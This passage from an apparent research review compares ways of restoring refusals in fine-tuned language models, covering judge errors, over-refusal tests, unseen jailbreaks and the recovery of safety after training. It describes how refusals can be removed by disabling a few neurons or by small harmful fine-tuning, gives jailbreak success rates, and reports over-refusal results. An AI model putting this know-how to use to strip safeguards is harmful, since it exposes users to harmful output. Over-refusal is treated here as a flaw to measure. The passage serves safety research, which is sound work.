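In the first row, the two Safe LoRA checkpoints are almost equally safe, but one is 18 points more accurate. A researcher could therefore report that the method loses almost no accuracy or a lot of it, depending on which checkpoint they chose. For Qwen3-8B on science, even the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary adapter. The apparent 44-point improvement on ARC may be largely due to the model giving readable answers again.

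The choice of harmful questions or of judge could also reverse a conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one of the four sources of questions and less safe on another. Models often seemed less safe under a judge that checks only for refusal than under Llama Guard, because they gave harmless answers without refusing. For the smallest Llama, the two judges' scores sometimes moved in opposite directions during training.

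Training length affects how much safety needs to be restored. On the checkable tasks, harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and rarer afterwards, while accuracy kept rising. By the last epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as before training. A study that stops training early may therefore repair damage that a developer aiming for the highest accuracy would never see. The researchers don't know why safety recovers, and their finding comes only from LoRA training.

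None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, but the judging problem also applies to repairs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same version of Llama Guard, and Mou and colleagues used an earlier one. If full fine-tuning made a model incoherent, its answers might be wrongly judged harmful, which would make LoRA look better by comparison. That can't have happened often in Mou and colleagues' experiments, because almost none of the fully fine-tuned models' answers were judged harmful. The opposite error occurs when a fully fine-tuned model refuses nearly everything, because its perfect safety score makes LoRA look weaker than it is.

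### Who tested harmless requests?

Over-refusal is a known risk of restoring refusals, and Han and Takahashi list it as one, but several of the main comparisons didn't measure it. The table sorts studies by how they tested models on harmless requests.

| Test of harmless requests | Studies |
|---|---|
| No separate test | Huang and colleagues; Xue and Mirzasoleiman; Xie and colleagues (*Safety Kernel*); Li and colleagues (*TRACE*); *LSSF*; *SafeGene*; *CSULoRA* |
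| Reading some answers | Mou and colleagues |
| Everyday instructions | SPECTRA |
| Harmless prompts, mostly resembling harmful ones | *ThinkSafe*; *SAVeR²*; *Safin-1*; *CLEAR*; SafeReAct; Gu and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |

Mou and colleagues already had the data to measure how often their models refuse harmless prompts. Their WildJailbreak test set includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, but the published results contain only attack success rates. The Canadian study used XSTest's 200 harmful prompts and left out the 250 harmless ones.

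Two studies in the table's last row tested models on harmless prompts after both full fine-tuning and training with an ordinary adapter. In *CLEAR*, Llama-3-8B refused 11 fewer of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts with the adapter than after full fine-tuning, and Gemma-2-2B refused two fewer. In Shi and colleagues' July study, the two methods' results differed on at most three of 218 ordinary image questions for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

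These results suggest that an adapter causes about as much over-refusal as full fine-tuning, or slightly less. Only the Llama difference is large enough to take seriously, and it comes from a test that detects refusals by their opening phrase. None of the four models was a reasoning model or had lost its refusals beforehand, so the original question about repair remains open.

### Jailbreaks the model hasn't seen

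Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks. They argue that stopping them usually requires other measures besides safety training, such as filtering prompts, running a separate detector or intervening while the model writes. That limit is reasonable for one paper, but the DirectRefusal adapters in *ThinkSafe* still let through many jailbreaks, and a rank-1 adapter may do the same.

Mou and colleagues trained on jailbreaks from SafeEdit and report strong protection against unseen ones. SafeEdit contains 48 types of attack, 15 of them in its training portion. The researchers tested on other collections, including SG-Bench, which contains harmful questions rewritten with six known techniques, and WildJailbreak, whose prompts imitate jailbreaks from real conversations.

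| Model | SG-Bench, before → with adapter | WildJailbreak, before → with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.63% → 0.85% | 40.05% → 7.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.82% → 0.07% | 18.30% → 0.45% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.55% → 0.06% | 56.70% → 7.15% |

The protection clearly carried over to new prompts, but it is uncertain how different those prompts were from the training data. SafeEdit's attacks came from the internet, where many jailbreak techniques circulate in several versions, so some SG-Bench techniques may closely resemble those used in training. That would fit the weaker results for Qwen and Mistral on WildJailbreak.

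All of these prompts were also fixed before training, but a real attacker can adapt to the repaired model and needs to succeed only once. Fixed prompts succeed slightly more often against LoRA-repaired models than against fully fine-tuned ones. Testing both kinds of model with the same automated attacker and the same number of attempts would show whether that gap widens.

### Training a repaired model again

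Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its safety training. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), which proposes a way to protect refusals during such training, describes how later training for capability often undoes earlier safety training. None of the studies compared here fine-tuned a LoRA-repaired model on a new task and then measured its refusals again. Mou and colleagues trained in three rounds, but each round added more safety data, which is an easier test than fine-tuning on a new task.

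The closest evidence comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which tested how easily refusals can be restored. Ten safety examples reduced attack success to 0% in models that had lost refusals through training on 100 harmless examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. Performance on other tasks mostly held up, except on one reading test after full fine-tuning. Adding a fixed opening to the model's input or answer also restored some refusals without any training. The researchers conclude that refusal is partly a shallow output habit, which makes it easy to lose and to restore.

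If that is right, a repair made with a few examples may be just as easy to undo. Repeating the harmful training undid the repairs in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, though those repairs copied internal states instead of training an adapter.

It is unclear in theory whether later training would weaken LoRA repairs more easily than other repairs. Another rank-1 adapter could exactly cancel a rank-1 repair in each matrix, while cancelling a full fine-tuning update would take many more directions. But later training can weaken refusals without reversing the repair, and there is no particular reason to expect it to change the weights along the repair's direction. To test this directly, researchers could repair two copies of a damaged model, one with an adapter and one with full fine-tuning, match them on attack success, and then fine-tune both on Alpaca. They would need to use several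 random seeds, since the seed alone can change compliance by tens of percentage points.

If the developer keeps an adapter such as Li and colleagues' TRACE separate from the model's weights, a provider can add it after a customer's fine-tuning, so the repair doesn't need to survive that training. This no longer holds if someone merges the adapter into the weights and then trains the whole model further.

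### Refusals that depend on a few neurons

The silencing experiments in *Safety Kernel* showed that someone with a model's weights can sometimes remove most of its refusals by disabling a small set of neurons. Ordinary safety tests don't reveal this weakness because they cover only the intact model.

Masked adapters could make refusals easier to disable. Xie and colleagues' mask lets the adapter change only the selected neurons, so it follows from the formula that silencing those neurons removes the adapter's entire effect. An unmasked adapter changes every neuron in the matrices it modifies, though the refusals it restores may still depend on a few of them.

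Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, trained models to refuse without relying on such a set. They first used a simple classifier to find the neurons most associated with harmful prompts. During training on a harmful request, they switched those neurons off for the first 50 tokens of the answer and trained the model to refuse anyway. The switched-off neurons can't help to lower the loss, so the rest of the network has to learn the refusal. Each harmful request came with a harmless one, for which all neurons stayed on and the model had to match the original model's token probabilities. The combined loss was

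L = 5 L_refuse + 0.5 L_match.

The training used 600 such pairs for four epochs and changed all the weights. Afterwards, the researchers searched each trained model again for the neurons its refusals depended on and disabled the new set, which is a harder test than disabling the old one. Across ten models, the number of harmful answers out of 313 fell from a range of 80 to 279 to a range of 1 to 44. The table shows six of the models, with GSM8K accuracy measured before any neurons were disabled.

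| Model | Harmful answers with neurons disabled, of 313 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 → 35 | 73.6% → 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 → 44 | 79.2% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 → 7 | 63.9% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 → 1 | 78.2% → 79.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 210 → 30 | 33.2% → 26.5% |
| Phi-4 | 273 → 1 | 90.2% → 88.3% |

Gemma lost the most, about a fifth of its mathematics score. The losses of about two points for Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4 could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of around one point.

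The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. When Ying and colleagues switched off random neurons during training, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave 209 harmful answers, compared with 2 when they switched off the same number of selected neurons. For two other models, the counts were 103 versus 7 and 217 versus 4. The studies of masked adapters lack an equally clear control for utility.

Matching the original model on harmless requests was just as important. Without that part of the loss, the three models were about equally resistant to the attack, but between 27 and 73 of their answers to 100 school mathematics problems contained typical refusal phrases, compared with none when it was included. This is a very easy test of over-refusal, since school mathematics rarely sounds dangerous, and the researchers didn't report results on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

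In one test, researchers disabled progressively more neurons in a trained 1B Llama model. With 10% of the ranked neurons disabled, a language model used to check the output rated none of the 313 answers coherent, yet the safety judge still counted 16 as harmful. The Canadian researchers found the same kind of error in Llama Guard, a different judge.

Nobody seems to have tried this training with a low-rank adapter. The masking would work the same way, but a rank-1 adapter might not have enough capacity to learn a second route to refusal. The defence also covers only attacks that remove neurons. Ying and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model or edit its weights freely, although a little harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals.
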